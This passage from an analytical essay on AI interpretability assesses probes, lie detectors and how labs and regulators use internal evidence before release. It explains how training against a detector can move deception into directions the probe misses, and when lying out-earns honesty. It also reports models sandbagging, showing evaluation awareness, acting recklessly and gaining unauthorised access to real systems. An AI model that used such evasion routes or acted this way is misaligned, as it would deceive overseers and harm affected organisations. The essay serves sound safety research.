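| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the request | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

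An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens. If each of 100 attack tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack makes up 91% of the average in a text with 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 1% in a text with a million. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues studied failed on long lists for the same reason. Scoring short windows of text and keeping the highest score mostly solved the problem, without the 22-fold increase in training cost that came with training on long texts. This method hardly helped with disguised attacks, for which the team had no comparable diagnosis.

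These results informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. The team recommends sending uncertain cases to a language model. In its tests, doing this for about 8% of requests produced fewer errors than using the probes or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Other studies of harmful requests found larger failures. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. This seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.999 that Google DeepMind's team had reported for unfamiliar prompts. Part of the difference may come from measuring accuracy instead of AUROC. If every harmful prompt scores 8 and every harmless one scores 6, the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 1, but a probe that flags scores above 5 will flag every prompt. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust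 Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes can also raise false alarms by reacting to technical words that biologists use in harmless discussions.

### What a lie detector detects

Another problem with probes for lying is that truth often correlates with something else in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted an answer as a lie if the answer contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Most probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

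But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting the type of prompt. When the team put both true and false answers after the character prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, both worse than guessing, while the scores of two others hardly changed.

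In another test, the team asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then gave the model a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes rated the wrong answer as more truthful, which suggests that they had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that many lie detectors fail when the true answer differs from the one the user expects.

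Von Klinski's team then trained a probe on examples in which the model had been told to answer wrongly, and it scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Such training helps, but it removes only the confusions that somebody has thought of. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed all the team's tests for such confusions almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the characters.

Even a probe that ranks answers well may miss most lies at an acceptable rate of false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

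New inputs are the biggest risk for people who try to understand a network only as well as a task requires, because their main reason to trust a probe is often that it has worked so far. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. Knowing the full mechanism should allow better predictions about unfamiliar inputs, but researchers who found it on a narrow set of prompts may have missed another mechanism that takes over on other prompts. Mathematical proofs are the most reliable on new inputs, as long as their assumptions hold.

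### Further training

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can change the mechanism an explanation describes. A feature may come to represent something slightly different, or a backup path may become the main one. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it, and that later training on an unrelated task can bring the ability back. If an auditor had correctly found the ability inactive, that finding would no longer hold for the retrained model.

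Some findings about a model still hold after further training. In *Segment-Level Coherence*, probes trained on the original models still worked after fine-tuning taught the models to use ciphers, with an AUROC of up to 0.9885. But a developer has to check to know which findings will last.

Rechecking an explanation after a model changes can take about as much computation as building a new one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a tool for comparing two related models. For a pair with 7.6 billion weights each, training the simplest version of the tool takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 0.95 × 10¹⁹ for an ordinary transcoder with the same number of features per layer. The full version takes roughly three times as many operations as the simplest one. Comparing the models this way is still useful because it directs attention to what changed.

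A proof about particular weights also no longer applies when they change, although a developer may be able to run the same proof program again. People who study training are better prepared for such changes, because they already follow a model from one checkpoint to the next. The Alignment Research Center would be too, if it could update an explanation after every training step.

### Training against the reading

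Using a lie detector in training may change what the detector measures without making the model honest. A developer with a good detector will still be tempted to use it this way, and Smith and Chughtai (2025) list its use in training among the possible benefits of a reliable deception detector.

Suppose an activation contains only two numbers and a linear probe gives them weights of 1 and 0, so its score is the first number. Before training, the model represents an intention to deceive as (3, 0), which scores 3. Training that rewards a low score could remove the intention, giving (0, 0). It could also move the intention to (0, 3) and adjust later layers to read it there. Both changes lower the score to 0, so training rewards them equally. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so many directions don't affect the probe's score.

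Something similar can happen when the detector affects only the reward and training never adjusts activations directly. If human reviewers give a convincing lie 2 points, an honest answer 1 point and an exposed lie −1 point, and the detector exposes a share q of lies, then a lie earns on average

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

Lying earns the model more reward than honesty if q, the probability that the detector catches a lie, is below one third. Even if q is higher on average, the model may learn one kind of lie that the detector nearly always misses.

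Training with lie detectors has produced both honest and deceptive models. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) reports that good detectors led to overwhelmingly honest models, while with poor ones more than 80% of responses became deceptive. The underlying study, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used 65,000 examples that paired truthful and deceptive responses. Models tended to be more honest when they learned from existing responses than when they could try out their own, presumably because they had fewer chances to find lies the detector missed.

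Better detectors might make this kind of training safer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* found that activations separate honest and deceptive responses more clearly in larger models. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with one billion weights to 14% in a model with 405 billion. However, the method was sensitive to differences between the detector's training data and the model's. Training can create such differences by changing how the model responds.

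Christiano's hope for mechanistic estimates is more ambitious. A probe measures one direction, but an estimate that accounted for everything affecting the output would still include a deceptive intention after it moved from (3, 0) to (0, 3). This is a good reason to expect stronger explanations to be safer to train against. The reason is much weaker for an explanation with large gaps, because training could move the problem into a gap. A developer could keep a second detector out of training and watch for disagreement with the one used in training, but both might miss the same change if they had learned from similar data.

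### The cost of larger models

Larger models are a particular problem for complete reverse engineering. Because a cross-layer transcoder links each layer to every later one, the number of connections grows with the square of the depth. Barez and colleagues give the total number of weights as

e d² (L² + 3L) / 2,

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's list of numbers, and e is the number of features per number in that list. With 40 layers, lists of 4,000 numbers and e = 32, the transcoder would have about 440 billion weights. The language model itself would have roughly 8 billion. Doubling its depth and width would make the model about 8 times as large and the transcoder about 15 times as large.

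Researchers can save money by using fewer features. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 60 hours on 64 of them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports using about 141 chip-hours to train a transcoder for a model with one billion weights. That transcoder captured about 75% of the variation it was meant to reproduce. *Cross-Layer TopK* made each training step 2.9 times faster.

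A large AI company could afford these sums, but the copy might still be inaccurate. When a cross-layer transcoder replaced the corresponding blocks of an 18-layer model without corrections, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

The best-known circuits in a commercial model are still those that Lindsey and colleagues traced in the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen count ten investigations of its behaviour, and describe open versions of the tracing method for models with about one to four billion weights. Work on larger commercial models has relied more on tools that need fewer resources, such as Google's probes and the written descriptions of activations in Claude Opus 4.6.

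Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes circuits harder to trace. At each layer, a router selects a few small networks, called experts, from a set that may contain 256 or more. If an investigator changes an activation, the router may select different experts later on. It is then hard to tell whether the output changed because of the activation or because of the new experts.

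Size threatens worst-case proofs too, but it is less of a problem for cheap tools such as probes.

### Explanations written by AI

People can't explain millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. In the standard method that Barez and colleagues describe, one model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes an explanation, such as "Python code that works with files". A second model is given only this explanation and predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

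The choice of passages matters a great deal. Suppose the feature really responds only to code that writes files, and the test has four passages:

| Passage | Real activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| Code that writes a file | 10 | 10 |
| Code that reads a file | 0 | 10 |
| Code that prints a word | 0 | 0 |
| A poem | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.58 shows that the explanation is wrong. If a recipe replaced the code that reads a file, the correlation would be 1, but the explanation would still be wrong.

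A model that explains features can repeat a systematic error across the whole dictionary of features, whereas a person who misreads one feature makes a single mistake. The model may also report only successes, or tailor its explanations to what researchers seem to want. If developers then use the explanations to improve the models that write them, the errors can reinforce themselves.

Barez and colleagues suggest having experts check a random sample of, say, 5%. For a million features, that means 50,000 explanations, or about two years of full-time work at five minutes each. The sample would give a good estimate of the overall error rate, but if only ten labels were dangerously wrong, it would miss all ten 60% of the time. They therefore also recommend planting misleading features to see whether the system is fooled.

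A feature's label may be correct but uninformative. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some accurately explained features revealed little on their own but showed patterns in an agent's behaviour when a language model grouped them.

By 2026, AI agents were doing more of the investigation. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent directs others that extract features, explain them and test hypotheses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines whether such a system can reproduce six circuit analyses done by people. Comparison with human analyses is a useful starting point, but an agent may have been trained on the published answers, and human explanations can be wrong, as they were for the networks that combine shuffles.

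Agents have done well when given a clear score to improve. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better ones, to improve an attention probe. It found a design that lowered the weighted error from 3.53% to 2.53%. Claude Fable 5 did not have similar success with the interpretability tools in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. More automated work will help most where researchers can measure whether an explanation is right.

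### Testing whether understanding keeps pace

A developer could test this by committing to a set of interpretability tools and an interpretability budget, perhaps a share of training cost, before training the next model. Investigators would use the tools to predict where the new model will fail, and a separate team would test those predictions on kinds of input not used to develop the tools. Repeating this over several generations of models would show whether the predictions became more or less accurate as the models became more capable.

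The same investigators could look for planted aims in each generation of models, then look again after further training, including training that penalised whatever their tools had detected. They would need to report how many aims they found at a fixed rate of false alarms, and give evidence that each model had the trait they were looking for. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that some models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If they don't, a lie detector's failure on those models is little evidence that the detector is faulty.

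Researchers could repeat the circuit analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku on each new model, using prompts chosen in advance. If about a quarter of the prompts still yielded satisfying insight on much more capable models, and interventions confirmed the circuits equally well, that would be good evidence that this kind of understanding was keeping up. A growing number of labelled features would not be good evidence of this, because a larger model also has more to explain.

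## What developers and regulators accept as evidence before release

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He eventually wanted something like a brain scan for AI. Developers would check a new model for problems such as a tendency to lie, a drive for power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, then treat whatever they found and scan the model again. Amodei thought such checks would probably become a key part of deciding whether to deploy the most capable models. He also gave a slower forecast, that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

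Anthropic is a long way from its goal of detecting most problems by 2027, which is a few weeks away. To meet it, a method would have to find more than half of the problems without raising too many false alarms. In the company's auditing game, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in at most 15% of attempts when they could not search the training data. A generous reading of "by 2027" extends the deadline to the end of that year, but Anthropic has had to release its models on other evidence in the meantime.

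### What decided the release of Claude Opus 4.6

With each major model release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes how the company decided what safeguards the model needed. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which another team criticised. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then decided.

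Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, an ability that would have triggered stricter requirements. The model scored too well on the relevant tests for them to rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job as things stood, although some thought it could with powerful enough supporting software. In one test, experimental software of this kind more than doubled the model's performance.

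A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, so Anthropic looked for signs of this. Another Claude model read 1,000 test transcripts, and researchers checked the ones it flagged and found no explicit case. Anthropic also compared versions of Opus 4.6 saved at different points in training, because a model that learned to hide an ability would start to score lower. Scores had clearly fallen on eight of about 200 tasks. Anthropic found innocent explanations for six, such as later versions refusing to answer questions related to weapons. It had no clear explanation for the other two, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic concedes that these checks could easily miss subtle underperformance.

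### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

The most informative internal evidence in the card comes from an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for two statements, one that the AI was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and one that it was having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, v, at every layer:

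v = h(told it is a test) − h(told it is a conversation)

They then removed a little of this direction while the model worked:

new activation = h − 0.1 × s × v

The factor s scales v to about the length of a typical activation in the middle layer. The model's answers started to break down at strengths above roughly 0.1. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other directions related to testing, including one that contrasted fiction with reality. As a control, they also steered with irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

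Suppressing the first direction made the model write about being tested much less often. It affected the model's behaviour as follows:

| Behaviour tested | Effect of suppressing the direction |
|---|---|
| Helping users with misuse, or obeying harmful instructions from an operator | Clear increase |
| Seeking power, preserving itself, or deceiving users unprompted | Smaller increase |
| Blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime | Stayed near zero |
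| Flattery, or misleading a user when told to | Stayed near zero |
| Answering practical biology questions | No significant change |

The first two rows come from an automated audit, in which other AI systems probe the model and grade the transcripts. After steering, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more in this audit than Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary testing may therefore have made the model look better than it would be in use, and the experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Anthropic suggests that reasoning about whether it is being tested may instead be part of how the model identifies people who want to misuse it. In that case, it would do the same with real users, and the original scores would better predict its behaviour in use.

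The reassuring results are uncertain as well. Anthropic used an activation oracle to look for unspoken awareness of being tested at 50 random tokens in each response to the blackmail test. The rate of detected awareness was very high before steering and still fairly high afterwards. Steering had nearly stopped the model from writing about tests, but much of its awareness may have remained, which could be why it still didn't blackmail anyone.

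Anthropic's researchers also compared the model's sparse autoencoder features at several checkpoints late in training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, and features for science-fiction AI had become less active on tests of blackmail and similar behaviour. The researchers saw nothing particularly concerning. Anthropic had earlier made the same comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness, but still released that model.

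None of this evidence was decisive in the release of Opus 4.6. The behavioural test results were already favourable overall, despite some bad signs such as the model's improved ability to hide sabotage, and Anthropic judged that none of the problems affected its decision. The steering experiment gave a reason to be cautious in trusting those tests.

### Twenty-four hours with Mythos Preview

A company's staff are usually the first to use a new model, often with broad access to company systems, so a check before public release may come too late. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the card, the company kept the model out of its internal agent tools during a 24-hour testing period. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about 12 assessments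 in parallel.

Anthropic's one-day check gave interpretability researchers a part in a decision that could have gone the other way. They and their colleagues found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which monitoring caught only later, when staff were using the model. A day is very little time for methods that can take hours to explain one behaviour. Anthropic plans to repeat and improve the check.

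Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model shows how easily readers can overestimate a safeguard. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

In the June card for its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability tools indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behaviour alone could not have shown this awareness, which matters because better instructions might fix an innocent mistake but not a knowing violation. Anthropic still released the model. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the July incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations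 in nine of 43 runs. It would be too strong to say that the June finding predicted this, since Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated.

### The evidence that changed the risk rating

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives four arguments for its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed:

| Source of evidence | Conclusion about unnoticed misalignment |
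|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training deliberately designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

Together these arguments can support "very unlikely" only if they would fail for different reasons. If earlier models had a hidden trait that no existing assessment can detect, the first and last arguments would both be wrong. Anthropic lists a related limitation, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude might share the blind spots of the models being assessed.

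Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the estimated misalignment risk from very low to low because of what models had done in a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the one at UK AISI, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the real internet.

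Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it had interpretability experiments and thousands of audit transcripts but did not know about the break-in. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

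Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, kept the rating at low, as did the card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same network with different safeguards, so evidence about that network applies to both models.

Internal evidence had previously been limited to a few separate experiments. For Mythos 5.2, an AI judge also scored audit transcripts after an investigator had examined them with interpretability tools. As cheema quotes the scale, a score between 2 and 5 means that evidence of a state such as evaluation awareness is weak or that the state isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the tools connect the state to a concrete choice. Anthropic used this scale to arrive at its 43% figure for evaluation awareness. The scale defines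 what investigators should report, but it doesn't set a share that would be too high to release a model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but calls Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model crosses a threshold "a function of vibes". The company gathers a great deal of data and then makes an overall judgement. That description also fits its use of evidence from the models' internals. In 2026 this evidence gave Anthropic reasons to raise or lower its trust in its behavioural tests, but there is no sign that it ever blocked a release or settled a risk rating.

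### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading companies also base their release decisions mainly on what models can do and how well safeguards contain them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches either level, an internal safety group assesses its safeguards and advises the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" that call for stronger protection.

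Neither framework required an explanation of the network before release. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the chain of thought for models that might deceive their overseers, but acknowledged that this would no longer be enough once models could reason effectively without showing it. UK AISI and the companies have since reported a decline in monitorability, which makes that concern more pressing.

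Both companies do use interpretability elsewhere, as in OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature and the probes that help protect Gemini from misuse.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to ensure that people can oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Seth and Sankarapu point out that overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but that the Act sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation has to be and no method for checking it. A company could offer a saliency map as its interpretation, despite doubts about whether such maps reflect what a network does. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026, but EU institutions have since moved to postpone that date.

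The criticism is fair, but Article 14 may not require a theory of the network. An overseer who sees a risk score of 0.8 needs to know what the number measures, how often it is wrong and when to ignore it. Ordinary testing can supply much of that information. Laws for particular industries sometimes require more. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions and so can't use opaque models.

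Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The article doesn't mention interpretability, but the requirement for state-of-the-art methods could come to include it if interpretability methods improve.

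California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law deals with a model's hidden aims after they affect its behaviour. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

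An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required more, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu say that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped its means of verification, including safety determinations by third parties and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. SB 53 does allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so they overstate the change when they list civil penalties among the provisions dropped.

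In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued against requiring companies to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what the law should require. He favoured making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. SB 53 largely follows this approach but doesn't single out interpretability. No method is reliable enough yet to change that advice, since a law requiring today's scans would mostly produce clean results of unknown value.

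### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what rules presuppose and what outsiders can check. They measure it on a scale of access. At the lowest level, an examiner can only query the model and read its answers. At the next, the examiner also gets documents about how the developer built and tested it. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, and white-box access includes the weights and activations. If a rule presupposes access at level A but outsiders can normally get only level V, the audit gap is the difference between the two levels.

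Seth and Sankarapu applied this scale to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and discussed seven in detail. All seven had a gap. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to having none, because it breaks broad principles into specific tests that an outsider can run. They judged that better access arrangements could partly close the gap for Article 55, but that SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk would need access that outside examiners did not have. They acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement as well as reading the law.

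The argument depends on which claims behavioural tests can support. The third row in this table is an addition to their list:

| Claim about a model | Are behavioural tests enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or error rate stays within a limit on specified inputs | Yes | Testers can sample the inputs and count |
| It has a dangerous ability | Yes | One clear success is enough |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Only if it is trying | A model can underperform on purpose |
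| It has no hidden aim and isn't deceptive | No | A model hiding such traits can give the same answers as one without them |

Even the evidence in the first row depends on testers interpreting the behaviour correctly. peralice saw a cheating rate of roughly zero for Fable 5.2 in almost every environment of a benchmark, and at first suspected the graders were faulty when they flagged some of its solutions. But the model had described its code with slightly different numbers from those the code used, and the difference was enough to change what the solution did. A reviewer who trusted the description would have counted those runs as honest.

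Seth and Sankarapu are right about the last row, but the phrase "the safety claims governance now demands" in their title overstates what the law requires. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate and reduce risks, and SB 53 requires them to publish their assessments, but neither requires proof that a model has no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify. The public may therefore mistake a legally sufficient report for proof of something the company was never required to show.

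They also put too much of the blame on lack of access. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate, and conclude that the method exists but outsiders cannot get the access to run it. That conclusion looks optimistic because lie detectors failed in later tests. Anthropic's investigators have full access to Claude's weights and still cannot say with confidence that it has no hidden aim. Giving a regulator the same access would not settle the question, though the regulator would at least know how weak the evidence was.

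Seth and Sankarapu propose legal limits on the weight given to behavioural evidence. They also propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary access that companies already give, using linear probes, swaps of activations between inputs, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Anthropic already compares models across training and steers them with directions much like those a linear probe would use. An outside examiner who repeated this work could check whether the company had reported it fairly and chosen sensible prompts, even if the methods remained too weak to rule out a hidden aim in the model.

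They also describe a retreat from verification. The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, the American institute was replaced by a body without "safety" in its name, and Google DeepMind turned to more pragmatic interpretability. The name changes are weak evidence of a retreat, since the UK institute has continued to test models for misalignment and evaluation awareness. Access to at least one company has also widened considerably since their paper came out.

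### How much outsiders see

The terms of access can vary widely, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release through the model's ordinary programming interface and received some information from Anthropic. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

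*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument in the August risk report using only its internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak reasoning, but they have no independent way to find a transcript that the company has overlooked.

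In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers, METR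 is a nonprofit that can only publish what it finds.

Giving outside reviewers closer access has already led to two findings that did not require anyone to explain a circuit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Unlike Anthropic, it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic also found the fourth cybersecurity incident only while preparing transcripts for METR.

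All of this access is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can still decide whom to admit and when. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing. Two months later, UK AISI's results appeared in the card for Mythos 5.2.

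Outsiders who see the evidence may also be unable to share it. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about redactions in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, the company refused to provide the unredacted version. Parliament therefore had to trust METR, which could examine the evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent parties cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions.
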